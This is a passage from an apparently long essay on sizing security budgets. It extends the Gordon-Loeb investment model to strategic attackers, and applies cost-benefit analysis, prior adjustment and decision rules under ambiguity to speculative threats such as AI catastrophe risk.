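Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit applied to every breach function that meets their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. He considered threats that enough money can remove completely, with the curve

*S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*,

where *b* is the cost of complete safety. If *k* is above 2, the best spend can come as close as one likes to 50% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions rule out complete safety, but Willemson showed that a small change to the far end of the curve satisfies them without moving the best spend. He then dropped a technical requirement about how smoothly the curve bends, which lets *k* fall towards 1, and the best spend can then approach 100%.

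The best spend on threat A rises from $3 million to $8 million if $16 million would remove the threat completely and *k* is 2, which Willemson's looser conditions allow. The remaining loss is then 16(1 − *z*/16)². Both curves start at a loss of $16 million and leave $4 million at the best spend, and the loss records could be identical in the two cases. A planner therefore needs evidence about how well the defences work as well as about the losses.

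Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who departed further from the original assumptions. According to *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021), Hausken tried curves on which early spending achieves little and later spending more. An organisation may face such a curve when a monitoring system is nearly useless until it covers most of the network. The best spend on some of these curves exceeds the 37% limit, and it can jump from one level to another as vulnerability rises. Krutilla and colleagues also cite a review by Farrow and Szanton, who concluded that the shape of the curve is an empirical question and that many plausible curves would break the limit.

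A large set-up cost has a similar effect. Gordon and Loeb assume the firm already has some security staff and equipment, so even a small extra sum helps. If Threat A's defences needed a $4 million system before anything else worked, the organisation should spend $7 million in total, or 44% of its expected loss, and would still be $5 million better off. If the system cost more than $9 million, the organisation should buy nothing.

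Losses to other people can justify much more spending. A company that loses its customers' records may pay for only part of the harm they suffer. In a 2015 extension that Krutilla and colleagues describe, Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors added these outside losses to the calculation. If the outside losses are at least 172% of the firm's own, the ceiling on what society would want the firm to spend is higher than the firm's entire expected loss. The threshold is *e* − 1 because the ceiling is 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the total expected loss, which exceeds the firm's own share once the total is more than *e* times that share.

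This too is only a ceiling. If Threat A cost outsiders $27.5 million a year on top of the organisation's $16 million, the best spend would rise from $3 million to $5.6 million. That is nearly twice what the organisation would choose if it counted only its own losses, but still far below $16 million.

### Later versions of the model

Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm buys its security anew each period, although much of it lasts for years. Krutilla and colleagues instead model a stock of security assets, such as software, equipment and trained staff, that loses part of its value each year. Each dollar in that stock costs the firm only its yearly depreciation plus the return the money could have earned elsewhere. The stock is the best size when the last dollar added prevents a yearly loss equal to that cost.

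Suppose Threat A's curve describes the stock of defences, which loses 20% of its value a year, and money could earn 5% elsewhere. The last dollar then has to avert only 25 cents of loss a year. The best stock is worth $7 million, costs $1.4 million a year to maintain and leaves $2 million of loss. Once the organisation has paid for the initial stock, this halves the loss that remains when it spends $3 million every year, for less than half the yearly outlay. The gain is smaller where defence spending goes mainly on wages for work that staff must repeat every year.

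Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for example after criminals discover a new software flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) uses a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. In one simulation, each attack directly triggers an average of 0.6 more, and those trigger others, so the long-run attack rate is two and a half times what it would be without this effect. Records from a few quiet years could therefore badly understate the risk.

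Callegaro and colleagues let the defender adjust its spending after each attack, and found that this did significantly better than spending at a fixed rate. This gives a budget holder a reason to keep some of the year's money in reserve for a burst of attacks. They assume that a breach costs the same whether or not it comes during a burst, but acknowledge that in practice costs may also rise during bursts, which would strengthen the case for a reserve.

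Rules can make spending move in steps. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension*, studied a planned Japanese government scheme that will rate companies' security from three stars to five. In their main example, a firm with an expected loss of 250,000 would spend about 38,700 by their formula. Three stars cost 60,000 and five stars cost 105,000. As more customers demand ratings, the firm's spending jumps from one threshold to the next, reaching the five-star level when nearly all of them do. The firm then spends 42% of its expected loss, above the supposed ceiling, because the rating also brings in business.

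Kanai and Matsuura then reduced the cost of three stars to 50,000, as a subsidy might. More firms joined early, but none went on to four stars, because the extra business no longer justified the extra cost. They call this the "checkbox compliance trap". In their model a cheaper rating also means weaker security, which isn't true of a real subsidy, so they may understate what subsidies achieve. Still, a planner should check whether current spending reflects expected losses or the price of the last certificate.

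Gordon and Loeb returned to security budgeting in September 2026 with their colleague Lei Zhou. *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) describes the eight obstacles they list to setting a security budget. One is that nobody sees the savings from prevented attacks. Another is that finance chiefs often control the money while security chiefs have the responsibility. They keep the original formula and say that spending should generally stay under 37% of expected loss. Because AI is changing the threats, they advise executives to keep updating their estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of defences.

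Those updates can raise or lower the best spend, so a planner who knows only that attackers are getting better can't tell whether to spend more. If AI doubled the number of attacks in Threat A, the best spend would rise from $3 million to $4.7 million. If AI instead helped criminals evade defences, so that each dollar achieved half as much, the best spend would rise to $3.7 million. But if each dollar achieved only a tenth as much, the best spend would fall to $2.6 million, because defence would be such poor value.

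### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb treat the probability of attack as fixed. This assumption suits floods better than fraud, because criminals can see many of the defences, change their plans and keep trying.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) added an attacker who pays for each attempt and stops when another attempt is no longer worth the cost. In one example, a successful breach costs the defender 10 units and earns the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1 unit and has a 75% chance of success if the defender does nothing.

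If the attacker makes only one attempt, the Gordon–Loeb formula gives a spend of 1.7 units, which cuts the chance of success to 27%. But the attacker's best response to that defence is to make between three and four attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 69%. The defender does better to spend 6.9 units, which lowers the chance of success per attempt to under 10% and makes no attempt worthwhile for the attacker. The defender's total cost, including the expected loss, falls from 8.6 units to 6.9.

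Ebel and Mitra found that the best defence against such an attacker generally costs substantially more than it would under the original model. Its cost can also jump after a small change in vulnerability, because a defence that almost deters an attacker may be much less valuable than one that does. They assume that the attacker is rational and that the defender knows the attacker's costs and gains. Real criminals may be less predictable, so a planner can't be sure exactly how much spending would deter them.

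Some attackers go elsewhere instead of giving up. As governments hardened official and military sites, for example, terrorists turned more to businesses and private individuals. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) analyses a defender with several locations and an attacker who sees how each one is protected. Protecting one location makes an attack on the others more likely. The defender should therefore keep making the attacker's best remaining target less attractive, until the most attractive targets are equally attractive.

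In a separate example, a bank has $6 million to spend on defending two systems. A successful attack would cost it $12 million if it hit the payments system and $4 million if it hit the records system. The attacker gains whatever the bank loses and strikes once a year at the system with the higher expected gain. The chance that an attack succeeds is 1/(1 + spending on that system in $ millions). Neither system was defended in the past, so all the attacks hit payments.

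| Plan | Spend on payments | Spend on records | Expected loss if payments are hit | Expected loss if records are hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend what attackers hit before | $6.00m | $0 | $1.71m | **$4.00m** |
| Split equally | $3.00m | $3.00m | **$3.00m** | $1.00m |
| Assume each target gets half the attacks | $4.07m | $1.93m | **$2.37m** | $1.37m |
| Make the targets equally attractive | $5.00m | $1.00m | **$2.00m** | **$2.00m** |

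The bold figures show where the attacker strikes. A planner who trusted the loss data would put everything into payments, expecting to lose $1.71 million but losing $4 million. Making the targets equally attractive to the attacker limits the loss to $2 million. If the bank had only $2 million to spend, it should put it all into payments and leave records undefended, because payments would still be at least as attractive a target. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) likewise found that a defender should sometimes leave a location unprotected.

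They also found that a defender does better to allocate money centrally. If the bank's two departments set their own defences, each has a reason to make the other the easier target, and the bank may pay for both efforts without reducing its total loss by much. A defender should sometimes decline even a free improvement at one location. If an attacker likes a target that matters little to the defender, protecting it would send the attacker somewhere an attack would do more damage.

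In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) compared protecting separate sites with spending on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorism, which can protect all the sites at once. In the bank example, taking $1 million from the budget for defending the two systems would raise the expected loss from $2 million to about $2.29 million. A $1 million measure that protected both systems, such as better detection of stolen passwords, would be worth buying if it stopped more than one attack in eight.

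Visible spending can also reveal information to attackers. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are weak. Extra protection for a weak site helps if someone attacks it, but may also show the attacker that the site is weak.

A loss record partly reflects the defences that were in place when the attacks happened. It is a better guide to accidental harms, such as equipment failures and staff mistakes, than to fraud and ransomware, because attackers move to other targets when a defender protects one. A planner should therefore estimate what attackers would do next as well as what they did last year.

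### Why the formula cannot size the spend on Threat B

The estimates for Threat A can be fairly inaccurate without doing much harm. If its true expected loss were $32 million, twice the planner's estimate, the best spend would be $4.7 million, but an organisation that stayed at $3 million would be only about $0.7 million a year worse off in total. This is because the best spend rises roughly with the square root of the loss, and small departures from it cost little.

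Vulnerability can be a more serious problem, because when it is high the best amount to spend can depend heavily on which family is used. Gordon and Loeb use an example in which *L* is $400,000 and α is 0.00001 per dollar. With β equal to 1 in the power family, the optimal spend for a vulnerability of 0.5 is about $41,000 in the power family and $47,000 in the exponential family. For a vulnerability of 0.9, it is about $90,000 in the power family and zero in the exponential family, where very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm does better to accept the loss. A planner with years of records on Threat A can check which family fits better by comparing losses before and after past increases in spending. Threat B has no such records, and nobody knows how often an attack or accident would get past a defence that has never been used.

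Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because risk-neutrality is unrealistic when a single loss could be ruinous. A $1 billion disaster could well ruin an organisation with a $6 million defence budget. Even if the organisation could bear the loss and knew that Threat B had the same curve as Threat A, Threat B's range of $1 million to $100 million would put the best spend anywhere from nothing to $9 million, or 1.5 times the entire budget.

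## Putting an expected value on a speculative threat

A planner could treat Threat B the same way as Threat A by multiplying each possible loss by its probability, adding the results for each threat, and comparing the totals. The best argument for this is that anyone who divides a budget already assumes probabilities, even if they don't write them down. Suppose the organisation in the worked budget spends $5 million on A and $1 million on B. That split is best only if B's expected loss is about $1.8 million. If B's loss must be either $1 million or $100 million, the planner is acting as if the higher figure had less than a 1% chance. Once the planner states that probability, colleagues can say whether they believe it. Some decision theorists reject single probabilities and use other rules, but averaging is the standard method, and they compare their own rules to it.

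### Averaging over the range

In the worked budget, the remaining loss rises in proportion to *L*, B's initial loss. A planner who wants the lowest expected total therefore needs only the average value of *L*. But for the same range of $1 million to $100 million, that average can be very different depending on how likely each value is.

| How the planner reads the range | Loss used for B | Spend on A | Spend on B |
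|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the two ends | $10m | $3.47m | $2.53m |
| Evenly spread on a logarithmic scale | $21.5m | $2.71m | $3.29m |
| Even odds on $1m and $100m | $50.5m | $1.88m | $4.12m |

The geometric mean usually understates the expected loss, although it seems a natural middle because it is ten times the bottom of the range and a tenth of the top. If *L* is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1 million to $100 million, it is as likely to fall below $10 million as above it, so its median is $10 million. Its mean is $21.5 million, because the large losses raise the average by more than the small ones lower it.

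Replacing the geometric mean with an even-odds average moves $1.59 million from A to B, and nearly all of that shift comes from the high figure. Doubling the low figure would raise the average by $0.5 million, while doubling the high figure would raise it by $50 million. A planner with a week to improve the estimate should therefore spend it checking the $100 million figure and its probability. The budget splits equally if the probability of the high figure is about 15%.

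### How much a whole society might spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applied the same reasoning to the chance that AI kills everyone. He began with the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at around $10 million. Economists derive such figures from how people treat small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them receive $10 million for one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person.

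In Jones's model, a person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. Humanity then survives with probability 1 − δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*,

where *u* is the benefit of consumption now, *V* is the value of the life that remains and β discounts the future. The best spend is the one at which the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it adds through a better chance of survival. If *s* is the share of income spent, this condition becomes

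*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *R*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and *R* is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. Jones used values that he considers low: 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 years for *R*. Their product is 1.8%, so even these values justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

For the full calculation, he assumed that spending can remove part of the risk, with diminishing returns, and that nobody can control the rest. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

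| Change from the baseline | Best spend, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, with an average of 8.1%. Jones placed no value on future generations in these calculations. The recommended spending is so high because a life is worth well over a century of average consumption, so people already alive have reason to pay a lot for a slightly better chance of survival.

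The 8.1% is an average of the amounts that would be best if the government knew each set of values. A government has to choose one amount without knowing them, and the best single choice may not be 8.1%.

The best spend also depends heavily on whose probabilities a planner accepts. With the other baseline values unchanged, it is zero in Jones's model if the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. If the danger is five years away, the threshold is about 0.39%. The forecasting tournaments described earlier put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, mostly below these thresholds. Jones instead cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. This disagreement is large enough to change the best spend from zero to a sixth of the economy, and the model can't resolve it.

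Jones has no data on how well the spending would work, either. His baseline, in which it takes a year of GDP to remove a quarter of the total risk, sounds pessimistic but may be too optimistic, because some spending might achieve nothing or make matters worse. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of a system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth but could also deflect them towards it. Some people who worry most about human extinction oppose building one for that reason.

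The effectiveness of spending matters just as much in the worked budget. Suppose B's expected loss is $50.5 million but no amount of money can remove more than a fifth of it. The budget is then divided as if B's expected loss were $10.1 million, and B's share falls from $4.12 million to $2.54 million. A planner who is certain that a threat is enormous may still have good reason to spend modestly on it if spending can remove only a small part of the loss.

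Jones's percentages count every life lost, so a company can't use them to set its own budget.

### The case from ordinary cost–benefit analysis

Many arguments for spending on extinction risks rely on the vast number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments shouldn't use this reasoning. Many voters don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed, and the reasoning would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley say the tests governments already apply to road safety and pollution are enough to justify the spending.

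Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% over a decade. This gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose a set of defences that would cost less than $400 billion and, in their judgement, cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

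1. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of Americans. The defences therefore cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

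The benefits exceed the costs by more than half, and about $517 billion of the benefits go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic. Combined with a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, that cut yields benefits over 20 times the costs.

Almost all of these assumptions are cautious, except the most important one, the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the defences would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call that a low bar, and it may be. On their most cautious figures, the programme would still pass at 1 in 1,600 but fail below that, and no experiment can show whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,600.

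The total is also a poor guide to the value of AI spending. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The whole programme could have a good return whether the return on the AI part was poor or very high. The pandemic spending can be justified separately, as a defence against a measured threat. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad occur about once a century, so cutting their yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic defences to cost less than that, so a planner who doubts all estimates of extinction risk could still have reason to buy them.

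### Why impressive estimates should shrink

Even if every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest one on a list will usually be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem and proposed a remedy. If three defences all avert nothing, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With 30 worthless defences, it will be about 2. Smith and Winkler also found that the overestimate is smaller when the true values are further apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate.

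An organisation that lists 30 speculative AI threats and funds defences against the most alarming one should expect to have overestimated that threat. The problem is worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because the least reliable are the most likely to rank first by mistake. A reader commenting on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* raises this concern about comparing AI safety research with cash payments to poor people, because researchers understand the short-term benefits of cash payments far better.

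The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the planner would have expected before seeing it. Holden Karnofsky argued for doing this with charities in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples is a site that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

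For a defence budget, suppose that past defences averted an average of $1 of loss per dollar, with a standard deviation of $1. If the prior and the error both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, the adjusted value is

(*m*/σ₀² + *e*/σ²)/(1/σ₀² + 1/σ²),

where *m* and σ₀ are the prior's mean and standard deviation, *e* is the new estimate and σ is the standard deviation of its error. A fraud tool with an estimate of $3 and an error of $0.50 adjusts to $2.60. An AI safeguard with an estimate of $30 and an error of $10 adjusts to $1.29. The safeguard looked ten times better than the fraud tool, but after the adjustment it is only half as good.

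Some claims become less persuasive as they get bigger. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate *X* has a standard error equal to *X*, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Karnofsky used this to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. A planner who simply multiplied the probability by the harm would have to pay, since the stranger could always name a number large enough to make up for any low probability.

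Karnofsky also worried that if donors took every estimate literally, charities would gain by advertising huge benefits and hiding the details. If a company set its defence budget the same way, the money would go to the team with the most frightening and least tested estimate.

He did not expect planners to use the formula directly, because nobody can agree on the right prior, and he preferred informal judgement to rough calculations. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for GiveWell and later co-founded Anthropic, went further in the discussion below the article. He argued that until people understand a danger such as advanced biological warfare well enough to counter it, they learn little from a detailed model, and that once they understand it, the case for acting will be clear without one. That may be true at the extremes, but many AI safeguards fall in between, where they probably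 help somewhat and planners still have to decide how many to buy.

### When the larger estimate still wins

Toby Ord, whose risk figures Shulman and Thornley later used, replied to Karnofsky that planners should adjust rough estimates, but that the size of the adjustment depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior with a mean and standard deviation of $1, a $30 return is essentially impossible because it lies 29 standard deviations above the mean. The fraud tool ranked above the AI safeguard largely because the prior gave almost no probability to the safeguard's estimated return.

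A lognormal prior, in which the logarithm of the return follows a normal curve, allows for a few exceptional defences. Suppose the median return is still $1 and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 1.5. About one defence in 85 then returns more than $30 per dollar. If the errors in the estimates have log standard deviations of 0.2 for the fraud tool and 1 for the AI safeguard, the prior lowers the fraud tool's median return from $3 to about $2.90 and the AI safeguard's from $30 to about $10.50. The AI safeguard now has a much higher median return than the fraud tool. Its mean return, which matters more for expected loss, is higher than its median, at about $15.

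The choice between these priors depends on how much defences really differ. With lognormal curves and the same errors, the medians switch order when the prior's log standard deviation is about 0.65, which puts 95% of defences within a factor of about 3.5 of the median. The planner should prefer the fraud tool if defences vary less than that, and the AI safeguard if they vary more.

Giving What We Can said that charities treating certain parasitic diseases were about 100 times as effective as typical health programmes in poor countries, but Karnofsky doubted the estimates behind that claim. Even in health, which has plenty of data, there was no agreed prior for how much programmes vary in effectiveness. Security has less data, but a planner can still list the organisation's past defences, work out what each achieved per dollar and see how widely the results vary. AI safeguards may not resemble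 any of those defences.

A planner should also check whether the experts have already made the adjustment. If Threat B's advisers lowered their probabilities because most predicted disasters never happen, lowering them again would count the same doubt twice. The adjustment can also raise an estimate. If a company estimates a threat at zero because it has no record of an incident, but similar threats have usually caused some loss, it should raise that estimate.

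In the worked budget, if the planner adjusts B's expected loss down by half, from $50.5 million to $25.25 million, the best spend on B falls only from $4.12 million to about $3.45 million, because the split depends on the square root of the loss.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected loss can be impossible to calculate if the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its size increases. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 100, a $10 billion disaster 1 in 1,000 and a $100 billion disaster 1 in 10,000. Each adds $10 million to the yearly expected loss, and if the pattern never stops, the total is infinite.

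The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that something similar can happen with climate change, and called the result the dismal theorem. People have little data on extreme warming, so the probability of very bad outcomes remains high. In the standard economic model he used, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions imply that society should give up almost everything it has to make the future slightly safer.

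William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that people don't treat a tiny chance of ruin as infinitely bad when, for example, they drive to work. Robert Pindyck argued that welfare losses must have a limit, which makes the expected loss finite. A distribution with fewer extreme outcomes can then sometimes justify more spending than one with many. But the expected loss now depends on where the planner sets the limit. In the example above, each tenfold increase in the limit adds another $10 million. A company has a natural limit, because it can't lose more than everything it owns, and Jones's model has one because he gives each life a finite value.

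Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. Supporters argue that nobody can tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion by judgement alone, so multiplying such a guess by a huge loss gives a meaningless number. They also want to avoid fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an astronomical gain should outweigh any ordinary good. A commenter on *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* adds that the small percentages people call conservative are often still too high.

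A planner who ignores risks below a threshold of, say, 1 in a million can get different answers by describing the same risk differently. An AI system might cause a disaster in 1,000 separate ways, each with a chance of slightly under 1 in a million. The planner would ignore all of them if he or she considered each one separately, even though the combined risk is nearly 1 in 1,000.

The same thing happens with spending. If Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points, each $1 million cuts it by an average of 2.5 in a billion. On their cautious figures, that $1 million saves American lives worth $1.6 million. A government that ignored probabilities below 1 in a million would approve the whole programme but refuse each $1 million purchase within it. Any threshold should therefore apply to the whole threat and the whole programme. Threat B would easily pass,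 since even its lowest yearly probability is 1 in 1,000.

### Other catastrophes in the background

So far, each calculation has assumed that if the defence works, the people it saves will go on to live normal lives. If other dangers are likely to kill them soon afterwards, the defence is worth less. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show how much less. Suppose each century of human life has value *v* and each century carries the same probability *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

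*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus the expected value of those after it. Multiplying the two gives *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk, and each is worth half a century of human life. But a defence that removes one percentage point of risk is worth a tenth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%.

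People who think extinction is likely usually also think that protecting humanity has astronomical value, and Thorstad shows that these beliefs conflict. The best way to reconcile them is to suppose the danger is temporary. If a risk of 20% per century lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon, since future technology may be more dangerous than today's. However, *High risk, low reward* leaves aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by helping a single authority manage the other risks. Many people who expect AI to be decisive would rely on that argument.

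Thorstad's result has little effect on the arguments of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley, who count mainly the remaining decades of people already alive. A risk of 20% a century is about 2.2% a decade, which would shorten those lives only slightly. The result undermines the calculation of a planner who multiplies a small reduction in AI risk by trillions of future lives without considering what else might prevent them.

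Other dangers can also make a defence against one threat more valuable. In 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck studied catastrophes that leave people alive but poorer. In their model, the risk of other catastrophes usually increases what a society should pay to avoid one more, because a further loss hurts more when people have less.

They also found that a society has to consider catastrophes together when deciding which to prevent. Suppose it faces two identical catastrophes and would permanently give up as much as 30% of its consumption to prevent either one alone. Preventing each one costs 25%, so each passes a cost–benefit test on its own. In a common version of the model, preventing one is as good as a 7.1% rise in consumption, but preventing both is only as good as a 4.5% rise. The second sacrifice hurts more because the society has already given up a quarter of its consumption.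 It should therefore prevent one and accept the risk of the other. The problem largely disappears when each defence costs a tiny share of income, but Jones's baseline for AI alone is 15.8% of GDP.

An organisation with a fixed budget also has to decide about its threats together because they compete for the same money. Suppose Threat C appears with the same $16 million loss and the same curve as Threat A. If B's two possible losses are equally likely, the best split of the $6 million without C is $1.88 million for A and $4.12 million for B. With C, it is $1.38 million each for A and C and $3.23 million for B. B's share falls by nearly $0.9 million even though the threat itself hasn't changed.

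## Choosing a rule when probabilities are only ranges

To average B's two possible losses, the organisation in the worked budget had to put odds on them, and even odds led it to spend $4.12 million on B. Suppose its advisers refuse to give odds. They agree that B's expected loss is between $1 million and $100 million a year, but think anything more precise would be a guess. Decision theorists have devised rules for planners in this position, many of them in response to an objection that Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, raised in 1961.

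### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) asked people to imagine winning $100 if they drew a ball of a given colour from one of the two urns described earlier, one with an even mix of red and black balls and one with an unknown mix. Within either urn, most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mix whether they bet on red or black.

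No single probability fits both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they must think that black has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn too. The two chances then add up to less than 100%, although every ball is red or black.

Ellsberg's second example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix.

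| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the same as the first, except that yellow also wins in both. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that a prize common to both options should not affect the choice between them. He called this the sure-thing principle, and it is one of the axioms from which he proved that a rational person acts as if every event had a probability.

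Ellsberg tried his examples on leading economists and statisticians. Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and so did Savage himself, who stood by his choices. A few colleagues' answers to hypothetical questions can't show how common these preferences are. Ellsberg wanted to show that reasonable people could understand the axioms, see that they had violated them and still not want to change their minds. He thought the minority who preferred the unknown urn were just as reasonable.

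Daniel Ellsberg expected ambiguity to be high where information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, such as information about the results of research and development or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. A budget for speculative threats may depend on both.

### Planning for the worst probability

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler gave a formal basis to the maxmin rule, under which a planner judges each option by the least favourable probability. If *C* is the set of probabilities that the planner considers possible, and *u*(*f*) is the benefit from option *f*, the value of the option is

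*V*(*f*) = the minimum, over all *p* in *C*, of Eₚ[*u*(*f*)],

where Eₚ is the average when *p* is the true probability. The planner calculates this minimum for every option and chooses the option with the highest one.

The rule explains the choices between urns. If the unknown urn could hold any mix, a bet on either colour might be worth nothing, while a bet on the known urn is worth $50 on average. If the person knew the unknown urn held at least 40 balls of each colour, a bet on it would be worth $40 under the rule.

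Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions acts as if following this rule for some set *C*. The caution comes from the condition that a person who is indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them lower than either. Someone who splits the stake between red and black in the unknown urn wins $50 for certain, so mixing can remove the ambiguity. The proof doesn't determine which probabilities a planner should put in *C*.

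In the worked budget, every split of the $6 million leaves the largest expected loss when B's loss is $100 million. A maxmin planner therefore spends as if that figure were certain, putting $4.71 million toward B and $1.29 million toward A. The remaining expected loss is then at most $24.5 million, the lowest maximum of any split.

The low end of the range doesn't affect the split, which would stay the same if the advisers raised that figure from $1 million to $50 million. But if one adviser persuaded the others that B's loss might be $400 million, B's share would rise to $5.67 million, even if they all considered that loss very unlikely. Checking the highest estimate therefore matters even more under maxmin than under averaging.

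### A less extreme rule

The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, introduced, lets a planner be cautious without looking only at the worst case. The planner gives each possible probability *p* a weight μ(*p*), which expresses how plausible it is. An option's value is then

*V*(*f*) = Σ μ(*p*) × φ(Eₚ[*u*(*f*)]).

The function φ expresses the planner's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary averaging. If φ flattens as the expected benefit rises, the planner is ambiguity-averse and gives a bad expected result more weight than an equally large good one.

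For example, let φ be the square root, and suppose the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black. A $100 bet on red then has an expected value of either $100 or nothing. The square roots of 100 and 0 are 10 and 0, which average 5, the square root of 25. This person would therefore value the bet at $25, and the same bet on the known urn at $50.

Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who hears different probabilities from several experts and has some opinion about how credible each expert is. Threat B's planner is in a similar position. Maxmin doesn't use these opinions once an estimate is in the range. It's also hard to tell under maxmin whether a wide range reflects poor information or a cautious planner, whereas the smooth model represents the two separately, with μ for information and φ for caution.

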